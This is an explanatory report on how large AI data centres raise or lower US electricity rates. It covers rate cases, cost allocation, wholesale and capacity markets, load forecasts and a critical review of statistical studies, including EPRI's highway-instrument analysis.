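# How AI data centres change local electricity rates, and how utility deals and the energy mix alter the result

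## How electricity rates are set and where a data centre affects them

A data centre is a building that houses computers and the cooling and power equipment they need. The largest ones, which serve artificial intelligence (AI), can draw as much electricity as a city, and they can raise or lower the rates that other customers on the same grid pay. If other customers bear part of the cost of new plants and lines, their rates go up. But a large new customer also helps pay for existing plants and lines, which can bring rates down. The outcome depends on what it costs to serve the data centre, how regulators divide that cost, and what generation is available in the region. Most of the evidence comes from the United States.

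A rate is the price a customer pays per kilowatt-hour (kWh), while a bill also depends on how many kilowatt-hours the customer uses. US households paid an average of 18.16 cents per kWh in August 2026, 3.4% more than a year before, according to the *Electricity Monthly Update* (2026) from the federal Energy Information Administration (EIA). They also used 7.9% more electricity than in the previous August, so in total they spent nearly 12% more. EIA calculates the average rate by dividing utilities' revenue by the electricity they sold. Because that revenue includes fixed monthly charges, the calculated rate is a little lower in months of heavy use. EIA expects the residential rate to average 18.2 cents in 2026 and 18.7 cents in 2027.

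### Power, energy and the parts of a rate

Power, measured in megawatts (MW), is the rate at which equipment uses electricity. Energy, measured in megawatt-hours (MWh), is the total it uses over time. Equipment that draws one megawatt for one hour uses one megawatt-hour, or 1,000 kilowatt-hours (kWh). Utilities have to build enough capacity to meet the highest power their customers draw at once, but the amount of fuel they burn depends on how much energy customers use.

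Suppose a hypothetical utility's customers use 24 million MWh a year and draw 5,000 MW at the peak. Their average draw is about 2,740 MW, which gives a load factor (average use divided by peak use) of 55%. A new data centre that peaks at 500 MW and averages 450 MW would have a load factor of 90%. It would use about 3.9 million MWh a year, the same as 390,000 households using 10,000 kWh each.

The rate that a household pays has several parts, and a data centre does not touch them all in the same way.

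| Part of the rate | What it pays for | How a data centre can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | Fuel and plant operation, or power bought from other generators | Extra demand brings costlier plants into use |
| Capacity | Enough plants standing ready for the hours of highest demand | A higher peak requires more plants |
| Transmission | High-voltage lines and large substations | New lines may have to reach the site or relieve crowded routes |
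| Distribution | Local poles, wires and transformers | Usually little, since the largest sites tend to connect at high voltage |
| Policy and disaster costs | Efficiency and clean-energy programmes, storm repair, wildfire prevention | Mostly indirect: more sales over which to spread the cost |

The proportions vary widely from place to place. *Electric Utility Distribution Costs* (Wiser, Barbose and colleagues, 2026) estimates that distribution alone cost between 1.3 and 7.2 cents per kWh in 2024, depending on the region, averaged over all customers of investor-owned utilities. The researchers work at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a federal laboratory that publishes much of the public data on US electricity prices.

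### The rate case

A regulated utility must ask a state commission to approve its rates. It does this in a proceeding called a rate case, where consumer advocates, industrial customers and others can challenge the utility's figures.

The commission first settles the revenue requirement, which California's Public Advocates Office's *Q1 2026 Electric Rates Report* (2026) defines as the total a utility may collect to cover its costs, including a return on investment. In outline:

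revenue requirement = operating costs + depreciation + taxes + (rate of return × rate base)

The rate base is the value of the long-lived equipment that regulators have approved, less the depreciation that customers have already paid. The rate of return blends the interest on the utility's debt with the return on equity, which is the profit that regulators allow on shareholders' money. The allowed return on equity for electric utilities averaged 9.84% in cases decided in the first half of 2026, according to S&P Global's *Average gas ROE edges down as electric holds firm in H1 2026* (2026). A utility earns the full allowed return only if it manages its costs and delivers its projects on time and on budget, according to California's utility regulator, CPUC (2025). Fuel and purchased power normally pass through to customers with no profit added, so a utility's earnings grow mainly with what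 it builds.

Suppose the invented utility builds a $100 million substation with a 40-year life, funded half by equity at 9.84% and half by debt at 5%, for a blended return of 7.42%. In the first full year, customers owe $7.4 million in return and $2.5 million in depreciation, or $9.9 million before income tax. Spread evenly over 24 million MWh, that is 0.04 cents per kWh, or about $4 a year for a household that uses 10,000 kWh. Twenty-five such projects would add about $100. The yearly charge then shrinks slowly as customers pay down the equipment, but it lasts for decades. Today's rates therefore still include the cost of lines that utilities built long before anyone planned an AI campus. Much of what utilities are building now is not yet included.

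Commissions trim the rate increases that utilities request. They approved 64% of the requested dollar value over the past five years, according to a Berkeley Lab analysis cited in *Retail electric rate increases outpace inflation with prices set to rise higher* (Martucci, 2026).

Cost allocation comes next, and this is where a data centre's neighbours have most at stake. The standard method, as Beer, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates*, lay it out, begins by sorting costs by function: generation, transmission, distribution and customer service. Analysts then ask what drives each cost, whether energy use, peak demand or the mere number of customers. Finally they assign it to customer classes such as households, shops and industry according to each class's share of that driver. (The authors work for the consultancy E3. The Data Center Coalition,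 an industry group, paid for their paper and reviewed it before publication. Their account of the mechanics is conventional; their conclusions about who pays deserve more caution.)

The choice of driver can shift millions of dollars in costs between customers. Suppose the invented utility has $400 million of generation and transmission costs to divide after the 500 MW data centre arrives. If the commission divides them by share of the system's peak, the data centre accounts for 500 of 5,500 MW, or 9%, and owes $36 million. If it divides them by energy, the data centre accounts for 14% and owes $56 million. Other customers pay $20 million more under the first method, even though the grid is the same in both cases. Parties to a rate case fight hard over this choice because engineers can defend either method for some kinds of equipment.

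The last step is to turn each class's share into charges. Households usually pay a fixed monthly charge and an energy charge per kWh. Larger customers also pay a demand charge, based on the most power they draw in a billing period, to cover the equipment needed to meet that peak. If a commission fears that ordinary charges will not recover the cost of serving a very large customer, it may approve a separate large-load tariff.

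A commission may rely on an allocation study for several years, and in that time a fast-growing class can outgrow the share of costs the study assigned to it. Beer and colleagues acknowledge this lag and recommend more frequent updates. They also distinguish a cost shift from a rise in rates. In their usage, a cost shift means that one group pays less than the costs it causes and another makes up the difference. Rates can rise without one, because new demand can make the whole system more expensive per kWh even when every class pays its proper share. A claim that data centres have caused no cost shift can therefore be accurate even when households are paying more because of them.

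### Two market structures

In much of the country, a single regulated company, called a vertically integrated utility, owns both the power plants and the wires. When a data centre asks for service, the utility adds it to its demand forecast, plans a plant or a power purchase to match, and asks the commission to let it recover the cost. A new plant enters the rate base, and the next rate case divides its cost among the customer classes. The commission therefore decides in public how much of the data centre's costs reach households. It can assign more of the new plant's cost to the data centre, for example, or require a longer contract. But once regulators have approved a plant, customers generally go on paying for it. If the data centre closes early or never opens, its share becomes a stranded cost that others may have to cover.

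In other states, which have restructured their markets, independent companies own most of the power plants and compete to sell electricity, while the local utility mainly runs the wires. Rate cases still set what customers pay for the wires, but the price of generation comes from a wholesale market that a regional grid operator runs under federal oversight. The largest of these operators is PJM, which covers all or part of 13 eastern and midwestern states and the District of Columbia.

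For each hour, the operator ranks generators' offers from cheapest to most expensive and accepts as many as it needs. The most expensive accepted offer sets the price for everyone. Suppose customers need 10,000 MWh in one hour, and the last plant accepted offers its power at $40 per MWh. If a data centre adds 500 MWh and the next plant offers power at $45, the original customers pay $5 more for each of their 10,000 MWh. That adds $50,000 to their costs for the hour, more than the $22,500 the data centre pays for its own energy. Most of the extra money goes to plants that were already running. Long-term contracts reduce the effect for many buyers, and the price may hardly change in hours when plenty of cheap plants have spare capacity.

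Some regions, including PJM, also hold capacity auctions, which pay power plants for committing to be available at future peaks in demand. When expected demand comes close to the available supply, the price rises for all the capacity that utilities and retailers must buy, and they pass the increase on to their customers.

These prices reach households without a rate case. A state commission can make a data centre pay for a new substation it needs, but it cannot require the wholesale market to charge only the data centre for tighter supply. However, investors in power plants carry more of the risk of building too much. Beer and colleagues describe the price effects as often temporary, because high prices attract new plants. That depends on whether developers can build and connect the plants, and in PJM they have faced a long queue.

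ComEd, the utility for Chicago and northern Illinois, passes higher power costs on to its customers without making a profit on them. Its price for supply and transmission is 10.103 cents per kWh from October 2026 to May 2027, about 53% more than two years earlier, according to *CUB alerts ComEd customers of new power price* (Chilsen, 2026). Chilsen speaks for the Citizens Utility Board, a consumer group campaigning for a state law on data centres, and blames both data centres' demand and PJM's slowness in connecting new power plants. The price is a matter of record, but it isn't enough to work out how much each cause contributed to the rise.

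The two structures can exist in one market. Some utilities in PJM own plants, so a high capacity price raises both what they pay as buyers and what they earn as sellers. Customers of utilities without plants don't get that offset. The consultancy Charles River Associates, in a report covered by S&P Global, found the largest retail effects in PJM among customers of the utilities most exposed to the capacity market, such as those in states that do not let utilities own generation.

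### What "local" means

Electricity has several prices, set at different scales, rather than a single price for the town around a data centre.

The smallest pricing unit is the node, a single point where power enters or leaves the high-voltage grid. Operators such as PJM calculate a separate energy price for every node. When the lines into an area are full, cheaper power from outside cannot get in, and prices rise at the nodes inside. A large data centre can raise those prices sharply. But households' suppliers mostly pay an average price for a zone, a group of nodes that often matches one utility's service area, so a price rise at one node has a smaller effect on what they pay.

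Capacity prices can cover a far wider area. PJM's auction for the year starting June 2026 cleared at $329.17 per megawatt-day across the whole region it serves, so new demand in northern Virginia helped set the capacity price for households near Chicago.

Regulators set the retail rate for the utility's territory. Households on the same tariff normally pay the same rate throughout it, whether they live beside the data centre or far from it. Unlike noise and construction traffic, the cost of a new transmission line therefore spreads beyond the area around the site.

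The last level is the state, where much of the public data is reported. State averages combine several utilities and miss effects that cross state borders, as USAFacts' *Are AI data centers driving up your electric bill?* (2026) points out. Averages across all types of customer can also mislead, because industrial customers pay much less than households. In August 2026 they paid 9.64 cents per kWh, a little over half the household rate. If sales to large customers on cheap tariffs grow faster than other sales, the all-customer average falls even if no household pays less.

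### The load that data centres bring

*United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) estimates that data centres used 192 terawatt-hours (TWh, or million MWh) in 2024, 4.7% of US electricity. This demand is hard for utilities to handle because of where it is located and how quickly it is growing, rather than its share of the national total.

Data centre demand is geographically concentrated. In Virginia, data centres already use more than 20% of the state's electricity, a share no other state has reached, according to *Powering Intelligence*, an Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) study by Blanford, Wilson and colleagues. They expect Virginia's share to reach 39% to 57% by 2030. In their middle scenario, seven more states pass 20% by then: Oregon, Iowa, Nebraska, Nevada, Wyoming, Arizona and Indiana.

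Rivera Rivota, Weigelt and colleagues (2026) calculate in *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States* that US electricity demand grew by only 0.5% a year between 2005 and 2025. A generation of planners and regulators therefore had little growth to plan for. Smith and colleagues now project that data centres will need another 17.4 gigawatts (GW, or thousand MW) of grid connections every year from 2024 to 2030.

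The two main forecasts for 2030 land close together:

| Forecast | Data centre use in 2030 | Share of US electricity | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smith and colleagues | 521–843 TWh, central case 649 | 9.5–15.3%, central case 11.8% | Expected shipments of chips and servers |
| Blanford and colleagues | About 380–790 TWh | 9–17% | Projects in operation, under construction or in planning; includes cryptocurrency mining |

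Two different methods roughly agree, which is reassuring, though the estimates from both have changed. EPRI's new projections are about 60% higher than its 2024 projections, while Berkeley Lab's revised figure for actual use in 2024 is at the low end of its earlier estimates. The percentages are less certain than the terawatt-hours because Smith and colleagues divide by an industry forecast in which all other US demand grows by 24% in six years. That looks high next to EIA's expectation, reported by Facilities Dive, that total consumption will grow by 1.3% in 2026. If other demand stayed at its 2024 level, the same 649 TWh would be about 14% of the total, rather than 11.8%.

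Data centres use electricity more steadily than households do, but Smith and colleagues estimate that they use, on average, only about 50% of the grid capacity they request. Owners want the spare capacity for backup and maintenance. A utility that builds for all the requested capacity may therefore end up with equipment for twice the average load it serves, though Smith and colleagues caution that the 50% figure is poorly documented. Use also varies with the type of work. In the Smith model, servers that train AI models run at 80% of their computing capability, while servers that answer users' requests run at only 20% in 2030. Blanford and colleagues also warn against treating announced capacity as a forecast of peak demand, because sites fill up gradually and some have their own generators or can cut their use.

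### Why rates were rising anyway

Wiser and colleagues found that average US electricity prices rose 29% between 2019 and 2025, but only 3% after inflation, and that they fell in real terms in 29 states. From 2024 to 2025 alone, the average rose 5.3%, twice the general rate of inflation. Data centres were multiplying at the time, but several other costs were also rising, so the faster increase was not necessarily due to data centres.

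Local distribution wires are the most widespread of these. After inflation, investor-owned utilities' spending on distribution has grown about four times as fast since 2014 as in the 20 years before, even though national demand hardly changed for most of that time. According to figures from the utilities' trade association, cited by Wiser and colleagues, 33% of distribution investment in 2025 was for hardening against storms and other hazards, 31% for expansion and 28% for replacing old equipment. Prices for transformers and other equipment have also risen faster than inflation since 2021. Between 2019 and 2024, investor-owned utilities' generation costs fell in real terms while their spending on distribution and transmission rose, according to slides by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and The Brattle Group (2026).

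Other causes are regional. Wildfire costs make up about 14% of the revenue requirement at two of California's big utilities, Southern California Edison and San Diego Gas & Electric, according to March 2026 figures from the Public Advocates Office. In the Northeast, utilities own little generation and buy power at wholesale prices, so their customers are exposed to increases in natural gas prices. Charles River Associates' *Retail rate trends in the US* (2026), commissioned by the utilities' trade association, attributes increases in both regions mainly to operating expenses that utilities recover without profit. The association has an interest in that finding, but it is consistent with how rate cases treat such expenses. Donohoo-Vallett, King and colleagues at the research firm Rhodium Group also describe overlapping causes, including gas prices, inflation, storm recovery and policy changes,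 whose mix varies by utility.

Electricity prices sometimes rose sharply before AI too. USAFacts, a non-profit that compiles government data, calculates that a state has historically had about a 1 in 20 chance of its residential electricity price rising by more than 20% after inflation within three years. A steep increase near a new data centre is therefore weak evidence, on its own, that the data centre caused it.

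Wiser and colleagues compared regions from 2014 to 2024 and found that distribution costs per kWh fell in Texas, the southern Plains and much of the West, where sales grew fastest, even though utilities there were spending heavily. Costs per kWh rose most where sales shrank, in some cases with only modest spending. Those regions differ in many other ways, and data centres account for only part of the growth. But any new customer adds to both the total cost and the number of kilowatt-hours that share it, so the cost per kWh can fall even when spending rises.

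## When new demand lowers rates and when it raises them: the theory

The average cost of a kilowatt-hour falls when sales grow by a larger percentage than the total cost of the system. Extra sales spread the cost of existing wires and plants over more kilowatt-hours, but extra demand also brings costlier plants into use and may require building new ones.

*The Economics of High Load Factor Customers*, an unsigned paper hosted by EPRI, gives a simple example of how new demand can lower rates. A utility has $1 billion a year in fixed costs and sells 10 TWh, so fixed costs come to 10 cents per kWh. A 1,000 MW data centre with a 90% load factor adds nearly 7.9 TWh, which cuts the fixed cost per kWh by 44%, to 5.6 cents. This assumes the utility spends nothing on new equipment, which the paper warns is often untrue. The assumption is hard to believe here, because at the example's 55% load factor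 the utility's existing peak would be about 2,100 MW, and it would have to serve almost half as much again without building anything. Still, the utility could add $788 million a year in fixed costs before the figure returned to 10 cents.

Most grids have spare capacity for most of the year because utilities build for a few hours of extreme demand. Latitude Media's *Grid efficiency could save utility customers more than $110 billion* describes a study by the consultancy Brattle Group of what customers could save if utilities used the existing grid more fully. Co-author Ryan Hledik called the findings a "proof of concept" and said states would have to do their own research. A data centre that runs day and night uses spare capacity, but it also adds to the peak unless it cuts back when demand is highest.

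### The short run: existing plants and lines

Building takes years, so at first a utility has to serve a new customer with the equipment it already has. Kay, Reaser and Taylor (2026), in *Processing Power*, worked out when other customers' bills would fall under those conditions. The authors, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas and the University of California, Davis, assume that the data centre causes no new fixed costs at all and pays the same rate per kWh as everyone else. Bills then fall only if fixed costs make up at least this share of them:

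minimum fixed share = (1 + d) / (1 + d + η)

Here d is the percentage growth in demand, written as a decimal. The elasticity of supply, η, is that growth divided by the percentage rise it causes in variable costs (fuel and purchased power) per kWh. When η is low, these costs climb steeply as demand grows.

Suppose a 14-cent rate consists of 9 cents of fixed costs and 5 cents of variable costs. If demand grows by 10%, the fixed part falls to about 8.2 cents, so the variable part can rise by about 16%, to 5.8 cents, before the rate is back at 14 cents. Kay and colleagues calculate that for new demand to lower rates, fixed costs would have to make up at least 56% of the bill in the median US market, and more than 80% in many markets. *The Economics of High Load Factor Customers* puts the fixed share of utility costs at roughly half. On that rough figure, the median market falls a little short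 of the 56% threshold, even with no new equipment to pay for.

The threshold depends heavily on how customers pay for generation. Kay and colleagues use the wholesale price as the variable cost of all the energy customers buy. That is reasonable in a restructured market, but a vertically integrated utility mostly pays for the fuel its own plants burn, so its average variable cost should rise more slowly. Kay and colleagues acknowledge that their measure suits regions with such utilities less well. They also point out that a data centre whose tariff only passes through the wholesale price would contribute nothing to fixed costs.

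### The long run: new plants and lines

Over a longer period, the utility can add capacity. *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (Watten, Bistline and Blanford, 2026) is mainly about past prices, but it also models a planner who meets demand at the lowest cost over many years while keeping a reserve of capacity above peak demand.

If the system has more capacity than the reserve requires, a small increase in lasting demand costs only what it takes to generate the extra energy. If it has none to spare, the planner must also add capacity:

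incremental cost = running cost + (1 + reserve margin) × (cost of new capacity − running costs it saves)

The last term is there because a new, efficient plant displaces older ones that cost more to run. In both cases, the average rate falls if the incremental cost per kWh is below the existing average rate.

Watten and colleagues give rough numbers. Wholesale power in the Northeast cost about 4 cents per kWh in 2014–2016. An efficient gas plant has fixed costs of about 2 cents per kWh, and adding 60% for the recent turbine shortage and 15% for the reserve raises this to just under 4 cents. The incremental cost is therefore below 8 cents, less than the average US retail rate of 12 cents in 2014–2016, so new demand should lower the average.

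That calculation includes a gas plant but no transmission lines or substations, and it uses a ten-year-old wholesale price. Watten and colleagues acknowledge that the model's simple result holds only if nothing prevents the planner from building, and only for small changes in demand. It therefore doesn't cover a campus that adds a quarter to a utility's peak demand.

### Two separate conditions

A falling average does not guarantee that existing customers pay less. That depends on what the data centre pays:

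- The average rate over all sales falls if the incremental cost per kWh is below the present average.
- Other customers gain only if the data centre pays more than the whole cost it causes, including any rise in market prices on the power they buy for themselves.

The second condition follows from the way a utility recovers its costs. Whatever the data centre doesn't pay, someone else must:

others' rate = (original cost + cost of serving the data centre + others' extra market costs − data centre's payment) / others' sales

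Leaving market prices aside, if the incremental cost of serving a data centre is below the present average, the data centre can pay less than the average and still leave its neighbours better off. If the incremental cost is above the average, it has to pay more than the average to avoid leaving them worse off.

### A worked example

Suppose a utility smaller than the one in the previous section sells 10 TWh a year for $1,400 million, or 14.0 cents per kWh. A 500 MW data centre with an 80% load factor adds 3.5 TWh a year and pays 8 cents per kWh, or $280 million a year.

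| Case | Extra cost | Data centre pays | Others' rate (cents/kWh) | Average over all sales (cents/kWh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No data centre | – | – | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| Cheap to serve | $250m | $280m | 13.7 | 12.2 |
| Expensive to serve | $403m | $280m | 15.2 | 13.4 |
| Cheap to serve, half the expected use | $188m | $140m | 14.5 | 13.5 |
| Cheap to serve, market price up $5/MWh | $250m + $50m | $280m | 14.2 | 12.6 |

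In the cheap case, each extra kWh costs the utility 7.1 cents. The data centre pays $30 million more than it costs to serve, and other customers save 0.3 cents per kWh. In the expensive case, each extra kWh costs 11.5 cents. That is still below the original average of 14 cents, so the average rate falls, but the data centre pays $123 million less than it costs to serve, and other customers' rates rise by 1.2 cents per kWh. The utility could truthfully report a lower average rate while all its existing customers paid more. To keep their rates from rising, it would have to charge the data centre at least 11.5 cents per kWh.

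The half-use case starts from the same $250 million, of which about $127 million is the yearly cost of equipment and the rest is energy at 3.5 cents per kWh. If the data centre uses half as much electricity as planned, the energy cost halves but the equipment cost stays the same. At a rate of 8 cents, each kWh sold contributes 4.5 cents towards the equipment, so the data centre covers its costs only if it uses at least 2.8 TWh a year, a load factor of about 64%. Smith and colleagues estimate that data centres use only about half of the capacity they request, which would put this one below break-even. A minimum bill could cover the shortfall.

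In the last row, the $250 million already includes the data centre's own power at the higher market price. The rise of $5 per MWh also applies to the 10 TWh that other customers were buying before, which costs them $50 million. This exceeds their $30 million gain, so they lose $20 million overall, even though the data centre has paid the utility's full cost of serving it. A rise of $3 per MWh would have been enough to cancel the gain.

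Even in the cheap case, people can disagree about whether 8 cents is a fair price. If the data centre paid the new average of 12.2 cents like everyone else, other customers would save another $148 million a year. In *AI Should Pull Its Own (Electric) Weight*, the environmental group NRDC argues that studies that find no cost shift usually mean only that data centres pay more than their directly attributable costs. NRDC wants them also to contribute at least as much to shared grid and policy costs as other large businesses do. How much more they should pay is a policy choice, limited by how easily a data centre could go elsewhere. NRDC expects data centres that must be close to their users to have the least choice of location.

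A surplus may also be too small for anyone to notice. Beer and colleagues cite an earlier E3 study of Amazon data centres in four utility territories, which found that the average site paid $3.4 million more than it cost to serve. For the utility in the example, a surplus of that size would lower other customers' rates by about 0.03 cents per kWh.

### When market prices rise for everyone

The market effect could be much larger. *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (2026) models 371 announced projects in Texas that would need 38.9 GW by 2030. In one representative case, they add 1.64 cents per kWh to household costs, of which 68% comes from wholesale prices and 32% from transmission charges. Letting developers build new gas plants near the data centres cuts the increase to 0.92 cents. Leaving the data centres out of the group that shares transmission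 costs raises it to 1.87 cents, because those costs are then spread over fewer kWh. Developers may never build some of the announced projects, so these figures are a better guide to how the increase divides between wholesale prices and transmission charges than to its eventual size.

Long-term contracts protect some buyers from such increases, but a data centre's own supply contract does not necessarily protect its neighbours. If it buys the output of a solar farm that was going to open anyway, that power is no longer available to other buyers. NRDC argues that only additional supply, meaning generation that would not exist without the contract, keeps market prices from rising. It is difficult to prove that a project would not have been built anyway.

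### EPRI's *Win-Win Watts*

EPRI's *Win-Win Watts* (2026) concludes that data centres and other new loads can lower electricity prices if the long-run incremental cost of serving them, including new capacity, is below the average cost. The white paper reviews theory and existing research and includes no new modelling. EPRI is a non-profit that works with more than 450 companies.

EPRI describes two ways for that to happen. If there is spare capacity, the main benefit comes from spreading fixed costs. If there is not, the average cost can still fall when new generation is cheaper than the existing fleet. In EPRI's illustrative curve, the average cost per kWh first falls as demand grows, then rises as the utility turns to more expensive plants and upgrades. The curve shows one average price for all customers, leaves out pollution and has no numbers on its axes. It shows why average costs could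 fall or rise, but readers cannot use it to predict which will happen at a particular utility.

The conditions EPRI lists are more useful. New demand is more likely to lower prices where electricity is already expensive, because new supply is then more likely to cost less than the average. In a cheap system, even ordinary new plants and lines may cost more than the average. EPRI also notes that large loads tend to settle where costs are favourable, which is where they are less likely to lower prices. This tendency is not universal, though, as Kay and colleagues found that industrial customers paid slightly more in US counties with data centres than in those without, at 8.07 against 7.70 cents per kWh in 2019–2023.

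Steady use is another condition for lower rates. EPRI puts the load factor of the US system at about 55% and says that analysts typically assume 70–90% for data centres, measured against operating capacity rather than the larger capacity that data centres request. A high load factor means more sales for each megawatt of equipment. But EPRI warns that this benefit depends on capacity being available. If the grid has none to spare, a constant load may force the utility to add expensive plants.

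Flexibility could help there. In field trials run by EPRI, AI data centres cut their power use by 10–20% during peak events with little disruption. If the 500 MW site in the example could reliably cut its use by 20%, the utility might need to plan for only 400 MW at the peak. EPRI does not expect such cuts to replace new capacity indefinitely, and it considers it an open question whether developers will be willing to make them.

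EPRI also argues that the right comparison is with future average costs, since many utilities are replacing old plants anyway. Suppose the utility in the example must spend another $100 million a year on replacements whether or not the data centre comes. The rate would rise to 15.0 cents without the data centre and, in the cheap case, to 14.7 cents with it. Customers would see their rate go up after the data centre opened, even though they would have paid more without it. This is a fair point, but it also gives utilities a reason to describe spending for the data centre as spending they had to do anyway.

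Sources disagree about whether new generation is cheaper than old. Watten and colleagues expect it to be, because technology has improved. EPRI notes that new plants often cost more than existing ones that customers have largely paid off. *Large-Scale Data Center Integration in Power Systems* (Xie, Kim and colleagues, 2026) likewise finds that new plants and grid equipment now cost far more than the value at which older equipment is carried in the rate base. Rates depend heavily on that book value, so an old plant that burns more fuel than a new one may still be cheaper for customers, who have already paid for most of it.

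### Where the theory can fail

The long-run argument works only if developers can build new supply. According to Xie and colleagues, data centres often arrive within 12–24 months, while new generation and transmission typically take three to seven years. Customers can therefore face short-run prices for several years, and for longer if new data centres keep arriving. Watten and colleagues list bottlenecks including a backlog of orders for gas turbines, scarce transformers, tariffs on solar panels and stalled federal approvals for wind and solar projects. They suggest that if these bottlenecks are temporary, regulators could delay connections or charge the inflated costs to the data centres.

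High prices may not attract enough new plants either. *AI for AI* (2026) models the Texas market and finds that, without new supply, data centre demand growing at the grid operator's projected pace would roughly double the average wholesale price within a decade. When an investor in the model can choose how much to build, each new plant lowers the price that the investor's other plants earn. The most profitable rate of investment therefore falls towards zero as capacity accumulates, even while data centres keep arriving. A company with no existing plants would have less reason to hold back, so the result matters most where a few large owners dominate or new companies struggle to connect to the grid.

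Utilities also have to invest in large steps. They can't build one-tenth of a transmission line, and they usually have to finish the line before the customer needs it. If the data centre in the example used only a quarter of its expected energy in its first year, other customers would pay 14.9 cents, even in the cheap case. They would benefit later if the site's energy use rose to the expected level.

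Both of the conditions above depend on incremental cost, which these steps make hard to measure. The customer whose request triggers a new substation seems expensive to serve, while the next one, who uses the leftover capacity, seems cheap. Xie and colleagues point out that new lines can also benefit other users, and that the parties often dispute what the utility would have built anyway.

The demand may also never appear. Developers often approach several utilities about the same project, and if each utility counts it, the combined forecast is too high. Xie and colleagues compare this with the queues of wind, solar and storage projects waiting to connect to the grid. Historically, less than a quarter of those projects have started operating. If the utility in the example built everything and the data centre never opened, the $127 million in equipment costs would remain and other customers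 would pay 15.3 cents.

In regions with capacity auctions, where prices depend on expected demand, an inflated forecast can raise what customers pay even if the data centres never draw any power.

Even if a data centre opens, it may not stay busy for the full life of the power plants and transmission lines that supply it. These can last 30 to 50 years, and EPRI warns that more efficient chips or new computing designs could leave some of them underused well before then.

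## Statistical studies of past retail prices and why they disagree

Economists have used past prices to test which of these effects has been stronger, and their results conflict. One study finds that data centres lowered household rates by a few per cent. Several find small increases or no detectable change, and another finds that ten data centres raise local rates by 13%. Most are working papers from 2026, and most use data that end in 2024 or earlier.

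### States where demand grew

The simplest test is to compare states. Wiser, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues, at Berkeley Lab and the Brattle Group, calculated that states where electricity demand jumped between 2019 and 2024 had lower prices overall. The Washington Post reported this result in an article quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Are new data centers boosting electricity prices?* (2025). Beer and colleagues report that more recent work by Berkeley Lab found a similar pattern everywhere except PJM.

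That pattern may not last. Storrow (2026), in *Electricity prices outpace inflation as data centers proliferate*, suggests that the 2025 price jump may be a sign that data centres are arriving faster than some grids can handle. Rivera Rivota and colleagues attribute the increase to various regional causes rather than to growing demand alone. One year of national averages isn't enough to show which explanation is right.

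Pyle and Simmons ran similar comparisons up to 2025 in *Have Data Centers Driven Up Electricity Prices?*, written for the Institute for Energy Research, a free-market advocacy group. In the half of states where electricity sales grew fastest from 2015 to 2025, prices rose 20.0% on average, compared with 39.4% in the other half. They conclude that the data "firmly rejects" the idea that data centres drive up prices.

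That claim is too strong. The sales figures cover every kind of customer, and Pyle and Simmons found a different pattern when they looked at data centres themselves. Prices rose 36.3% in the ten states with the most data centres and 28.1% elsewhere. With only 50 states, a gap that size could be chance, so it doesn't establish that data centres raised prices, but it doesn't rule that out either. Pyle and Simmons also count a small server building the same as a large campus.

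Sales growth and smaller price rises could also be linked because customers use less electricity, or move away, when it is expensive. The link therefore doesn't have to mean that growth holds prices down. Watten and colleagues find signs of this in utilities' accounts, where a utility's total costs appear to fall when business customers' demand rises. They can think of no theoretical reason why extra demand would lower total costs, and they attribute the pattern to businesses cutting their use or leaving when prices go up.

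### How the choice of site distorts a comparison

Developers don't choose data centre locations at random, which can create selection bias. If they prefer places where they expect electricity to stay cheap, those places will have lower prices than others for reasons unrelated to data centres.

In an invented example, rates without data centres would rise 10% in one state and 30% in a second, where wildfires are forcing utilities to rebuild lines. Developers expect this and build in the first state, where their demand adds another 5 percentage points. Rates then rise 15% in the first state and 30% in the second. In a simple comparison, data centres would appear to have held rates down by 15 points, when they actually raised rates in the first state by 5.

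The bias can also make data centres appear to raise rates more than they do. Watten and colleagues suggest that developers may favour utilities that can connect them quickly, and that keeping the staff and equipment to do so may be expensive. Data centres would then cluster where rates were already high or would have risen anyway, and a comparison would wrongly attribute this to the data centres. The researchers call this explanation speculative.

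Researchers can remove part of the problem by comparing each state with itself over time, a method called state fixed effects. This accounts for anything about a state that stays the same, such as its climate or its distance from gas fields, but not for changes in what developers expect. Those expectations have probably shifted as wildfire costs grew and queues for grid connections lengthened.

### EPRI's comparison using the 1947 highway plan

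Watten and colleagues, two of whom work at EPRI, address selection bias with an instrumental variable, a factor that influences where data centres go but has no other connection with electricity prices. They chose the total length of interstate highway that federal planners proposed for each state in 1947. Data centres need fibre-optic cable, and companies later laid much of the country's cable along those highways. The 1947 proposals also can't have been a response to today's electricity rates.

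Watten and colleagues first predict each state's data centre capacity from its planned highway mileage, along with its population, economic output and household electricity sales. They then test whether households paid more or less in states with more predicted capacity, for a given amount of electricity sold. Using predicted instead of actual capacity is meant to exclude the influence of electricity prices on developers' choices.

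Their data cover 2015 to 2024, when companies added 21.3 GW of data centre capacity in the contiguous United States, excluding cryptocurrency sites. They report that doubling capacity cut household rates by 3.5% (95% confidence interval 1.4% to 12.1%), but their coefficient of −0.035 implies a fall of about 2.4%, because the model uses logarithms. The effects on commercial and industrial prices were smaller.

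They also estimate that data centres cut the average household's rate by 6% between 2019 and 2024. They get this figure by applying the ten-year coefficient to the growth in capacity over those five years. When they analyse those years separately, the effect is half as large, which would make the reduction a little under 3%.

One reason to doubt the size of the effect, and perhaps its direction, is that highway mileage predicts data centre capacity only loosely. The first-stage F statistic, the usual measure of this, is 7.9, below the customary minimum of 10. Watten and colleagues use a confidence interval that remains valid with a weak instrument, which is why it is so wide. For 2019 to 2024, the F statistic is 21.6, well above the minimum.

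Simpler methods show almost no effect. Without the instrument, the coefficient is −0.003 when each state is compared with itself and −0.001 when states are compared within regions. The estimated response of prices to capacity added in the same year is zero, with or without the instrument. Watten and colleagues take this as a sign that the benefit needs time to appear, which is plausible, but the result would be the same if there were no effect.

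The instrumental estimate makes data centres' effect on rates look more favourable than the simple estimate does. If data centres had mainly sought out states with low or slow-growing rates, correcting for that should have made the effect look less favourable. For the correction to be right, data centres must have favoured states where rates were otherwise going to be higher, an explanation that Watten and colleagues call speculative. Alternatively, highway mileage may be related to electricity prices in some way that population and economic output don't capture. For example, states with more highway mileage tend to be larger, and may have different land costs, power plants and distribution networks.

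The highway plan never changes, so the instrument can't be combined with state fixed effects. Watten and colleagues instead compare states within 16 regions. California, Florida, New York and Texas are each their own region, so they have no neighbours to be compared with and add little to the estimate. Virginia is compared only with the Carolinas.

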